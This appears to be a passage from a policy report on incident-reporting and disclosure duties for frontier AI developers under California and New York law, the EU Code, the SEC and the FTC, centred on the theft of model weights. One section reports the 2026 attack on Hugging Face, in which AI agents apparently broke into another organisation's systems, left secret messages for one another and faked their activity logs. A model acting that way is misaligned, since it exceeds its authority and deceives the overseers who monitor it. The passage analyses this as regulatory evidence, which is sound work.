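Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that can be reportable before anyone has suffered harm. The reporting duty applies to all frontier developers, including those with too little revenue to count as large, but only large developers can be fined for failing to report.

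Signatories of the EU Code promise to report "serious incidents". The Code's glossary doesn't define the term and gives priority to the AI Act's definitions. The Act's definition lists harms such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure, but not the theft of model weights. However, Commitment 9 of the Code sets a deadline for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach", which expressly includes the exfiltration of model weights. The glossary defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or an "unauthorised actor".

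New York's reports will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

| | California | New York (from January 2027) | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline after a theft of weights | 15 days, but only if it causes death or injury | 72 hours, but only if it causes death or injury | Five days, with no injury needed |
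| Shorter deadline | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same as California | Two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for 24-hour notices | DIGIT; a suitable authority for 24-hour notices | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| First report | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and any link to internal use | Same as California | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model involved, and response |
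| Later reports | Optional | Optional | Every four weeks until resolved, then a final report within 60 days |

The deadlines also start at different points, though none helps if the developer never notices the intruder. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a developer that strongly suspects a theft could argue that it is still investigating. That argument is harder to make under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act and starts the 72 hours as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The Code also covers breaches that a developer suspects "with reasonable likelihood".

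A 24-hour notice to the police doesn't replace the 72-hour report to DIGIT, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

### A theft in which nobody gets hurt

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model. The developer discovers the theft a month later and finds no sign that anyone has used the copy.

The part of the American definition about weights doesn't cover the theft, because it requires a death or injury and the theft has caused neither. The part about loss of control has the same requirement, so it wouldn't cover the theft even if a court accepted that a developer loses control of a model when a thief has a copy.

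Harm from a catastrophic risk is harder to rule out. It can include the loss of more than $1 billion in property, and both laws count intangible property, so the theft of a very valuable set of weights might qualify. But the developer still has its own copy, and neither law counts a fall in the value of its shares. A bigger obstacle is that a model must have played an active part, such as carrying out a cyberattack or evading its developer's control. In this example, human spies carried out the theft, and the model was only the file they stole. The theft could qualify if the spies had instead used an autonomous agent, built on another frontier model, to break in.

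The part about deception doesn't fit either, because the spies, not the model, deceived the developer. So the developer apparently wouldn't have to report the theft in California or New York.

The 24-hour rule probably wouldn't require the developer to report the theft, even if it expected the thief to misuse the model within days. The rule applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer could argue that no such incident had happened yet. California's courts might reject that argument, given the instruction to interpret SB 53 liberally, but the wording favours the developer. If somebody died a year later because of the stolen model, the theft would become reportable, though the developer would first have to find out that its model was involved.

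Under the EU Code, the developer would have to tell the AI Office within five days. The Code's glossary clearly includes theft by outsiders, so the developer would have a weak case if it argued that its model did nothing and that the Code covers only breaches caused by "the involvement of their model". The reporting commitment also applies throughout a model's life, including before release. A developer that hasn't signed the Code has a better argument for not reporting, because it has only the Act's general duty to report serious incidents, and the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention weights.

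The Code also requires more useful evidence. An official could compare the chain of events in the first report with the developer's Security Goal to check whether the developer had claimed it could stop this attacker. The final report must include a root cause analysis that covers any protections that failed. An American report needs only a "short and plain statement", so even if someone had died, the state might learn that a thief took the weights but not which control failed.

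California might still hear about the theft from an employee, because its whistleblower rules also count thefts of weights that cause only a loss of property. That wider definition affects which employees the rules protect, but it doesn't add to what the company must report. A protected engineer could tell the Attorney General about violations of SB 53, or about company activities that pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

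The company also couldn't safely repeat public claims that the theft had disproved, such as that no government could copy its weights. Those statements would be misleading, and the company couldn't claim to have made them in good faith. It could avoid this problem under the state laws by saying nothing, although federal securities rules might require a listed company to tell its investors about the theft.

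### The breaches of summer 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was the first prominent test of California's reporting rules. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July 2026, and five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

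Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, also thought OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. Without death, injury or enormous damage, only the part of the law about deception could apply, and public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests arguably didn't protect OpenAI, because OpenAI's test measured hacking ability and wasn't designed to elicit deception. That exception is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena thought it would be hardest to show that the attack demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

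The case for a duty to report became stronger in late August, when METR published an investigation. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs is a clear example of using deception to undermine monitoring. It is still debatable whether the attack also demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, but this is easier to argue now that METR has found that about 700 agents took part. Snow had spoken before METR published these findings, but his office still took a narrow view in September, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

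This sequence supports one of Arnold and Llerena's main criticisms. A developer may need a long investigation to find out whether its model deceived it and how much the risk has increased, yet regulators need incident reports because they lack that information.

KQED reports that OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the attack, but not which ones or when. Under the Code, OpenAI had five days from learning that its models were involved to report to the AI Office, so its report was due by 26 July at the latest. Virkkunen has said that companies did report incidents, but the dates don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

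Even less is known about the other incidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover any of these cases. It isn't clear whether Anthropic notified an authority before it told the public.

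Attorneys general had to seek the information themselves. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company. Under California's narrow reading of SB 53, OpenAI may not have had to report any of the roughly 80 incidents that Bonta cited when he sued it.

### Ways to close the gap

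In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted the law to cover models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not the theft of OpenAI's own weights, because the victim would be the developer rather than a third party.

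Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report model theft even when it has caused no harm. This would better address stolen weights, and legislators could require it by deleting the words "that results in death or bodily injury" from that part of the definition. It would add little work for developers, since the American reports are so short.

DIGIT can write rules that require additional reporting, so New York might not need new legislation. California's Office of Emergency Services has no similar power to widen the definition. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but the annual review it requires covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

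### Summaries of risk from internal use

Both states also require large developers to submit confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. These are due every three months unless the developer arranges another reasonable schedule. In California the developer can set that schedule itself and tell the state in writing, but in New York DIGIT has to agree to it. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that current state guidance sets quarterly deadlines.

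An official could learn something about security from a good summary. A developer that uses AI agents to write its software may let them work on systems close to the weights, so a serious assessment would consider whether an agent could copy the weights out. If that risk appeared in one summary but not the next, the official could ask what had changed. But the summaries needn't discuss foreign spies or burglars, because those risks don't come from internal use.

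The summaries are also no more reliable than the assessments they are based on, and neither law sets a minimum standard for those assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies have to report only when they assess a risk, they have an incentive to skip assessments or do them less rigorously.

### Who can read the reports

California exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports to the Attorney General from its public-records law. New York also exempts incident reports, but its exemption for the summaries seems to contain a drafting error. It refers to assessments submitted under section 1421 of the RAISE Act, while the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A journalist could therefore argue that the summaries are open to request, though a court would probably treat the reference as a mistake.

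California must allow only staff with "a specific need to know" to see reports about internal use, and New York must take reasonable precautions to allow only authorised staff to see them. Neither law expressly applies the same limit to other incident reports, such as a report of weights stolen from a model already on sale.

California's officials may share incident reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to the developer's cybersecurity and to national security. The law doesn't expressly give them the same permission for the internal-use summaries. In New York, DIGIT may share both kinds of document with other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General.

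Arnold and Llerena criticise limits on sharing because federal agencies are often better placed than states to deal with threats to national security. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulation. Pooling reports would give officials a better chance of noticing that one attacker had targeted several developers.

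The annual reports will contain much less. From 1 January 2027 California must produce anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed, and its Attorney General must do the same for employees' reports. New York's annual reports start a year later. Even if California reports no incidents, several thefts of weights could have happened without injuring anyone. Any incident it does report will be anonymised, but there are so few large developers that readers may be able to guess whose defences failed.

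The full reports would be valuable to an attacker. The risk is probably greater in Brussels, because while the developer is still making repairs, the AI Office's files may already describe how the intruder got in. But even a short American report could help an intelligence service that had stolen model weights, since it would reveal that the developer had noticed the theft. Where a rapid report would interfere with the response to an incident, Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a simple notice at first and a fuller report once the developer has resolved the incident. This would also keep the most sensitive details out of government files while an attacker could still use them.

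## What do the SEC's disclosure rules and the SolarWinds case show?

If someone steals a developer's model weights and nobody is hurt, the developer may not have to report the theft to California or New York, but it may have to tell the public if its shares trade on an American exchange. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what listed companies tell investors. It has had rules specifically on cyberattacks since 2023, when it also sued the software company SolarWinds for allegedly lying about its security.

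### Reporting a breach

The SEC's rules require a listed company to announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it "material" (SEC, 2023). The company does this under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for important news between regular reports. It must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely impact. An incident is material if reasonable shareholders would probably care about it when deciding whether to invest, a test that comes from older court cases.

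The deadline starts when the company judges the incident to be material, rather than when it discovers the intruder. The rules require the company to make that judgement "without unreasonable delay", but it could still spend weeks working out whether the intruder had copied anything.

Unlike the state laws, the SEC's rules don't depend on death or injury. JD Supra's *SEC Adopts New Rule on Cybersecurity* reports that they define an incident as an unauthorised occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's systems or the information on them. Copying secret weights jeopardises their confidentiality.

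The US Attorney General can delay an announcement that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The delay can last 30 days, and can be extended by another 30 and, in extraordinary national security cases, by a final 60. A theft by a foreign intelligence service could easily qualify, so the public might not hear about it for four months, though the Justice Department would know.

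### The annual description of security

Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for disclosures outside the financial statements, requires a company to describe in its annual report its "processes, if any" for assessing, identifying and managing material cybersecurity risks. The company must also explain how its board oversees those risks and what role managers play. The words "if any" mean that the SEC, like California and New York, sets no minimum standard, so a company with no process can comply by saying it has none.

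The company must also disclose whether it uses outside assessors, consultants or auditors, but it doesn't have to disclose what they found or which attackers it prepares for. An investor could learn that the head of security briefs the board every quarter without learning whether an engineer could steal the model's weights.

### What the SEC cut to avoid helping attackers

The SEC's March 2022 proposal went further and would have required a company to report when it discovered an incident, whether the incident was continuing, whether anyone had stolen or altered data, and whether the company had fixed the problem.

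Some commenters warned that an announcement during an attack would tip off the intruders and make them harder to remove. Others feared that news of a weakness would attract new attackers to the company and to others that used the same supplier. Some thought the required detail would help attackers plan. Other commenters wanted companies to disclose more, including losses of intellectual property and standardised ratings of each incident's severity.

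The SEC's final rule focuses on an incident's effect on the company. It drops the separate requirement to report on repairs, and companies may leave out technical details about their systems, weaknesses or planned response if publishing them would hinder that response. For annual reports, the SEC replaced the proposed "policies and procedures" with "processes", partly to spare companies from publishing operational details that attackers could use. It also dropped a proposed requirement to disclose directors' cybersecurity expertise, though this had little to do with the risk of helping attackers.

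These cuts make sense for investors, who mainly need to know what an attack might cost. But they make the reports much less useful for checking a security claim, because a regulator would want to know whether the company has fixed the vulnerability. The SEC had to cut so much because companies publish these reports. An authority that receives documents in confidence, as the EU's AI Office does, can ask for more.

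The cuts did not satisfy everyone. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* reports that an industry coalition had supported disclosure of how companies manage cyber risks but objected to public disclosure of attacks before they were contained.

Companies sometimes tell investors more than they have to. In January 2024 Microsoft reported under Item 1.05 that a Russian state group had read senior executives' email, although it said the attack had not materially affected its operations. It said the intruders got in by guessing the password of an old test account, and in March it added that they had also reached some of its source code. Outsiders could learn a good deal about a failed control from these disclosures, but only because Microsoft noticed the intruders and chose to explain the attack.

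### What SolarWinds told its customers

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their computer networks. Before the well-known cyberattack on the company, SolarWinds published a "Security Statement" for customers on its website. The statement claimed, among other things, that SolarWinds enforced a strong password policy and gave employees only the access their jobs required.

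According to the SEC, people inside the company described its security quite differently. An engineer warned in 2018 that the remote access set-up was not very secure and that an intruder could exploit it unnoticed until it was too late. Timothy Brown, who led the company's security work, gave presentations in 2018 and 2019. One described its critical assets as very vulnerable, and the other called access to critical systems inappropriate.

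Covington's *Court Narrows SolarWinds Case to Company's Pre-Cyberincident Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) describes how, in 2020, attackers working for a state compromised SolarWinds' Orion software and used it to enter the systems of many public companies and government bodies. SolarWinds did not discover the attack, which became known as Sunburst. FireEye, a security firm that used Orion, found it while investigating a breach of its own systems.

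The SEC opened an investigation and, according to Gibson Dunn's *Dismissal of Much of SEC's SolarWinds Complaint Has Potentially Broad Implications*, asked companies it thought the attack had affected to provide information voluntarily. On 30 October 2023 it sued SolarWinds and Brown, and in February 2024 it amended its complaint to add detail about what they had allegedly known. Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement* notes that the SEC had never before alleged intentional fraud in a cybersecurity disclosure case.

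### What the judge threw out

On 18 July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal district court in Manhattan dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds. The table is based on the list of holdings in Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds*.

| What the SEC challenged | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security Statement on the website | Claim survived | Specific assertions that the alleged internal evidence contradicted |
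| Press releases, blog posts and podcasts | Dismissed | Too general for an investor to rely on |
| Risk warnings in securities filings | Dismissed | They already warned of serious attacks and their consequences |
| Announcements after the attack | Dismissed | The SEC relied on hindsight and speculation |
| Internal accounting controls | Dismissed | The law covers financial accounting, not cybersecurity |
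| Procedures for passing incidents up to executives | Dismissed | Isolated mistakes don't prove that a system is inadequate |

The claim about the Security Statement survived mainly because the statement gave factual descriptions of the company's password and access practices, and the SEC alleged that employees had repeatedly reported the opposite. SolarWinds argued that it had written the page for customers, but investors could read it too. Access controls were also very important to the value of a company that sold software for managing customers' networks.

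The SEC had less success with claims based on vaguer statements. A company that boasts on a podcast about its commitment to security hasn't said anything specific enough to be false. Securities law therefore gives developers the same reason to be vague as the state laws do.

The SEC's claim about accounting controls would have given it far more power. Federal law requires listed companies to keep internal accounting controls that, among other things, allow access to assets only with management's permission. Morrison Foerster's *The SEC’s Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds Fall* explains that the SEC counted source code and computer networks among those assets. By the same reasoning, model weights would be an asset, and the SEC could have punished a listed developer for guarding them badly even if the developer had never made a false statement.

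Engelmayer rejected this reading because the statute refers to "accounting" controls, which keep a company's financial records and transactions accurate. This seems right, since few people would call a weak password an accounting problem. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the SEC would need a good reason to try the argument again. For now, the SEC can police a developer's statements about its security much more easily than the security itself.

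### How the case ended

The ruling didn't establish that the Security Statement was false, because at that stage a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation of the law. The SEC would still have had to prove those facts.

It never did. On 2 July 2025 the two sides told the court that they had agreed a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On 20 November they instead asked it to dismiss the case permanently. The official notice, the SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), attributes the decision to "the exercise of its discretion" and cautions against reading it as the agency's position on other cases. It doesn't explain what had changed since July. (The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss,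 and Releases* (2025), the document the parties filed, dates the complaint to 20 October 2023 and the ruling to July 2025. Both dates appear to be errors.)

The SEC may have dropped the case because its evidence was weak, because its policy changed under new leadership, or both. The July 2024 ruling is a weaker warning to companies as a result, since the agency dropped the case even though a breach had occurred and it had internal documents.

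### What it took to bring the case

The SEC would probably never have examined the Security Statement on SolarWinds' website without the Sunburst attack. The statement had been public for years, but nothing in it suggested that it was wrong. The attack gave investigators a reason to check, and it came to light because a customer noticed it. The theft of an AI developer's model weights may never be noticed, in which case regulators would have no similar reason to check the developer's security claims.

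The attack itself was weak evidence of whether the statement was true, because a company with excellent passwords can still be breached by a foreign intelligence service. The SEC's case depended on emails, presentations and internal assessments, which it could subpoena once it was investigating. It then had to compare each document with a particular sentence in the statement. A regulator checking a developer's framework would have to do the same, and could start before a breach by asking for the latest internal assessment of each control the framework describes.

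American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* reports that industry leaders feared the SEC would "weaponize" honest internal risk assessments and discourage security chiefs from writing down weaknesses. The fear has some basis, because a frank memo was among the best evidence against SolarWinds. But the memo hurt the company only because its website claimed the opposite. A company can avoid the problem by correcting its public statement, which is what a regulator would want.

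Because some companies will prefer to stop writing memos, an authority that relies on internal documents needs rules about keeping them. The five-year rule in California and New York doesn't help much, because it covers the documents developers publish, not the internal reports that might contradict them. The two states' bans on false statements are otherwise easier to use than securities law, since the state doesn't have to show that a statement mattered to investors.

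### Which developers the rules cover

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) called Anthropic the world's first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only if companies with other major businesses are excluded. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been listed for years, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June.

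Anthropic must now report any material breach within four business days of judging it material, but it hasn't yet had to publish an annual description of its security. An advisory committee had suggested requiring that description in the documents companies file before they first sell shares, but the SEC required it only in annual reports. Anthropic's first annual report is due around the end of March 2027. Its security description will be worth comparing with the company's Risk Reports, because investors could sue over a false statement in either.

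Investors have little other leverage over Anthropic. Its co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, so ordinary shareholders who dislike what they read about its security can't vote the leadership out.

OpenAI was still private in early December 2026. It submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents to the SEC in June (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Its president, Greg Brockman, has since said that it expects to be ready to list in 2027 (TechCentral.ie, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Until it lists, neither Item 1.05 nor Item 106 applies to it. The general ban on securities fraud already applies, because it also protects people who buy shares privately. If OpenAI misled investors in its current funding round about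 a theft of weights, both they and the SEC could sue.

Foreign companies with shares listed in the United States, such as Alibaba and Baidu, have a lighter duty. They must tell American investors about a material incident only if they have disclosed it elsewhere, for example to a foreign stock exchange. A Chinese developer that kept a theft secret at home could therefore usually keep it from American investors too.

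### Would investors care about stolen weights?

The theft of Anthropic's newest model would almost certainly be material. The company sells access to a small family of models and took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. It can pay for these only if customers and lenders keep trusting it. A reasonable shareholder would want to know if a rival or a foreign government had a copy of its main product.

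Anthropic could still argue that a particular theft was immaterial. A spy agency that keeps the weights to itself takes no customers from the company, and a model loses much of its commercial value once a better one replaces it. Those arguments are reasonable for an old, nearly retired model but weak for a current one, partly because news of the theft could bring new regulation and expensive security work. The SEC also wants companies to resolve doubts about materiality in favour of investors.

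The same theft might matter less to Alphabet's shareholders, because the company earns most of its money from advertising. Its lawyers could argue that losing one model wouldn't noticeably change the company's results, even if the model was as dangerous as Anthropic's. That argument might fail, because damage to a company's reputation can also make an incident material. But the rule is based on harm to shareholders, and a stolen model could do great harm to the public while hardly affecting a very large company's profits.

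### The rules may not last

The SEC announced in January 2026 that it intended to reform Regulation S-K, according to Taft's *SEC Releases Statement on Reforming Regulation S-K Disclosure Requirements*. In April, five financial trade associations asked the SEC to abolish Items 106 and 1.05, or at least to narrow them and protect companies from lawsuits over forward-looking statements about cybersecurity. They objected that Item 106 singles out one risk for special treatment, according to freewritings.law's summary of their letter. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asks for the same relief for foreign companies.

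Another suggestion, in Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*, is to simplify Item 106 so that it avoids "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices". A regulator who wants better security would see that pressure as one of the rule's main benefits, but the SEC's job is to inform investors, so it has less reason to value it.

Neither item appears to have changed by early December. In November the SEC proposed cutting disclosures about executives' pay, and reforms of the sections on business, risk and governance were still to follow, according to Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026). A separate proposal would lighten disclosure duties for all newly listed companies for at least five years. The examples of relief in A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda*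 (2026) concern audits and pay rather than cybersecurity.

If the SEC did abolish Item 1.05, a listed developer could more easily keep quiet about a theft, but it still couldn't mislead investors. SEC staff advised in 2011 that companies must disclose a cyber incident if omitting it would make their other statements misleading, and the SEC kept its earlier guidance in force alongside the 2023 rules. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a claim that Alphabet had misled them by treating security failures as a future risk when it already knew about a flaw in its Google+ social network. A developer would risk a similar claim if it warned investors that someone "could" steal its weights after someone already had.

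## How has the FTC policed companies' security promises?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against almost any business that misleads its customers, publicly traded or not. It has brought data security cases since the early 2000s, so it has long experience checking companies' security promises against their practices.

### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a 1983 policy statement, a company's claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning it is likely to affect what they choose or do. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive.

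The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone, that anyone lost money, or that a hacker got in. Someone who picks a service because it promises encryption it doesn't provide has relied on false information, even if nobody ever attacks the service.

The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. A developer that advertised its ability to keep out criminal gangs might therefore have to produce the tests behind the claim. Asking for those tests would be much easier for the FTC than proving that a gang could break in.

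The FTC can find a practice unfair even if the company made no promise about it. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC can therefore act before a breach, but only if it shows that such injury is likely.

### Four cases

The hotel group Wyndham told visitors to its website that it protected their data with industry-standard practices, including encryption and firewalls. According to the FTC, hackers broke in three times in 2008 and 2009 and took the card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to over $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The FTC alleged that Wyndham's hotels had stored card numbers in readable text and used passwords that were easy to guess.

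Wyndham argued that the ban on unfair practices didn't cover cybersecurity and that the FTC had never told companies what standard to meet. In August 2015 a federal appeals court rejected both arguments, which confirmed the FTC's authority over data security but did not resolve the facts of the case. Wyndham settled that December without paying a fine. It agreed to run a programme for protecting card data for 20 years, with annual audits against the payment card industry's own standard.

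Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *FTC Enforcement Actions* (2019) lists LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, among companies the FTC accused of failing to protect data reasonably. The FTC did not allege that LabMD had broken a promise. An employee had installed a file-sharing program that exposed a file on about 9,300 patients. In 2016 the FTC ordered LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. Two years later an appeals court struck down the order as "unenforceably vague", in the words of Fox Rothschild's *FTC Brings Clarity To Its Data Security Enforcement Orders*. The court assumed that LabMD's security had been unfair, but objected that the order didn't specify what the company had to do.

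The same problem would arise with model weights. If the FTC ordered a developer to keep its weights "reasonably secure", the two sides could argue for years about what that required. A court could easily enforce an order to keep a register of every copy. The ruling led the FTC to change its approach. Andrew Smith, then its director of consumer protection, said in May 2019 that its data-security orders would become more specific, according to WSGR.

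The FTC doesn't need a breach to bring a case, as its action against the video-call company Zoom shows most clearly. From at least 2016, Zoom advertised end-to-end encryption, meaning that only the people in a call can decrypt it. The FTC alleged that Zoom held keys that could have let it access meetings, and that it used weaker encryption than it claimed. The final order, in early 2021, banned further misstatements and required a security programme with outside assessments. Zoom paid no fine, and two of the five commissioners dissented because they thought the settlement was too weak.

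Journalists and researchers exposed Zoom's claim in 2020, partly by examining the software on their own computers. They couldn't check a claim about model weights this way.

The web-hosting company GoDaddy boasted of "award-winning security". According to the FTC, it failed to use multi-factor authentication, monitor for threats or secure connections to consumer data. Mondaq's *FTC Action Against GoDaddy Reinforces Urgency of Strong Data Security Practices* adds that GoDaddy kept no inventory of its equipment and software and did not divide its network to contain intruders. Attackers repeatedly got into customers' websites between 2019 and 2022 and redirected some visitors to malicious sites.

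GoDaddy's phrase "award-winning" is as vague as the boasts that the SolarWinds judge dismissed, but the company also claimed to take reasonable and appropriate measures against intruders, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GoDaddy and Provides Guidance on Security Practices*. The FTC treated such words as an implied promise that basic controls were in place. GoDaddy settled, so no court tested that reading. If that reading is right, a developer that promised "robust" security for its model weights could face FTC action for not knowing where all the copies were. The reading would be less useful for a claim about state attackers, because nobody agrees which controls such a claim implies.

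The FTC finalized its order against GoDaddy in May 2025. MLex's *US FTC finalizes order with GoDaddy over data security failures* (2025) reports that the order bans false statements about security and requires a comprehensive security programme. GoDaddy must also use multi-factor authentication and automated tools that monitor for attacks, according to ThaiCERT's *The FTC Accuses GoDaddy of Cybersecurity Failures Spanning Several Years*. These requirements make the order much more specific than the one against LabMD.

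### The standard order

Most of these cases end in a settlement, and the terms have become fairly standard:

1. The company writes down a security programme and puts someone in charge of it. It assesses its risks, introduces safeguards against them and tests whether the safeguards work.
2. An outside assessor examines the programme, often within the first 180 days, and then every two years for up to 20 years.
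3. Under newer orders, a senior manager certifies to the FTC each year that the company has complied.
4. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek fines. ThaiCERT gives a maximum of $51,744 per violation for GoDaddy, as of January 2025.

The FTC generally can't fine a company the first time it deceives consumers, so a false security claim may lead to little more than legal fees and a long period of supervision.

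Such an order would give a regulator a list of required controls and regular outside checks, neither of which California's and New York's AI laws provide. But a company comes under an order only after the FTC has found something wrong, so a developer that hides its weaknesses well may never face one.

### Do the assessments work?

Facebook's record suggests that the older assessments were poor at finding problems. In 2011, the company settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about privacy. The settlement required it to obtain an independent assessment within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years, according to IAPP's *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*. Facebook hired and paid the accounting firm PwC to do the work.

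In April 2017, PwC reported that Facebook's privacy controls had been adequate over the previous two years, according to Courthouse News. During that period, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data about millions of users through a personality quiz. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* says that Facebook already knew about the misuse when PwC reported, but that it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC.

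PwC did test Facebook's practices, and 30 of its report's 54 pages described how, according to CPO Magazine. The problem was largely the standard it tested against. An audit compares a company with criteria fixed in advance, but IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* explains that these assessments only certified that a company met a standard it had set itself. If Facebook's standard barely covered what outside apps did with data, PwC could truthfully report that Facebook met it.

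In *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, examined the assessments of Google and Facebook. She classes them as "attestations", in which the assessor starts from assertions made by the company's management. According to IAPP's *New white paper explores FTC privacy audits*, she thought the FTC should reject such vague reports, in which companies chose what to cover.

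Gray worked from heavily redacted public copies, so the assessors may have done more than she could see. Her main criticism still holds, because it concerns the method rather than the missing details. Gizmodo Australia reported that she wanted the FTC to tell assessors what to cover, including how data moves through a company's systems and any violations of the order during the period. An assessor of an AI developer could similarly trace every copy of the model weights from training to deletion and investigate each known incident.

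Broad wording in an order can also make compliance hard to assess. Facebook gave phone makers such as Apple and Samsung access to users' data, including data about friends who thought they had blocked sharing. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that Facebook relied on an exception for "service providers". Without a settled meaning for that exception, an assessor would have struggled to tell whether Facebook was complying.

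News reports about Cambridge Analytica, not an assessment, led to the FTC investigation that ended in Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019. The new order gave the FTC a say in who assesses Facebook and barred the assessor from relying mainly on what managers say.

The FTC's first order against Twitter had a similar weakness. In 2009, hackers took control of Twitter's administrative systems, in one case by guessing a weak password. The resulting order, made final in 2011, required outside assessments every two years for ten years. From 2013 to 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, and more than 140 million people provided them. Twitter also used this information to target advertisements. Several assessments fell due in those six years, but the practice became public only when Twitter disclosed it. The company paid $150 million over the practice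 in 2022.

Outside assessment may still be useful despite both failures. The assessors answered narrow questions for a client that had chosen and paid them. Under newer orders, the FTC usually must approve the assessor, who must explain the evidence behind each finding. These changes are sensible, but it is uncertain whether they catch more problems, partly because the FTC seldom publishes the assessors' reports.

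### Would a false claim about model weights be deceptive?

Developers usually write about the security of model weights in frameworks aimed at officials and specialists. But the FTC could argue that the frameworks are on public websites and that customers also read them, or at least read news reports about them. It would have a much stronger case if the developer repeated the claim in its advertising or on a sales page.

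Materiality is a bigger obstacle. If a developer falsely claims that no employee acting alone can copy its weights, a customer who pays for a chatbot to help with emails might not care, because stealing the weights alone wouldn't expose the customer's conversations. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, but the developer could try to rebut that presumption. This would be harder if it had built its reputation on being the safest company in the market, since it would have to argue that its own selling point doesn't influence buyers.

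The security claim is clearly material to a business that has paid to customise a model with its own data, because the customised weights are valuable to the business and may reveal some of that data. If Fireworks AI had misled customers about its security, the claim would have been material to the businesses whose weights were taken from the firm in October 2026.

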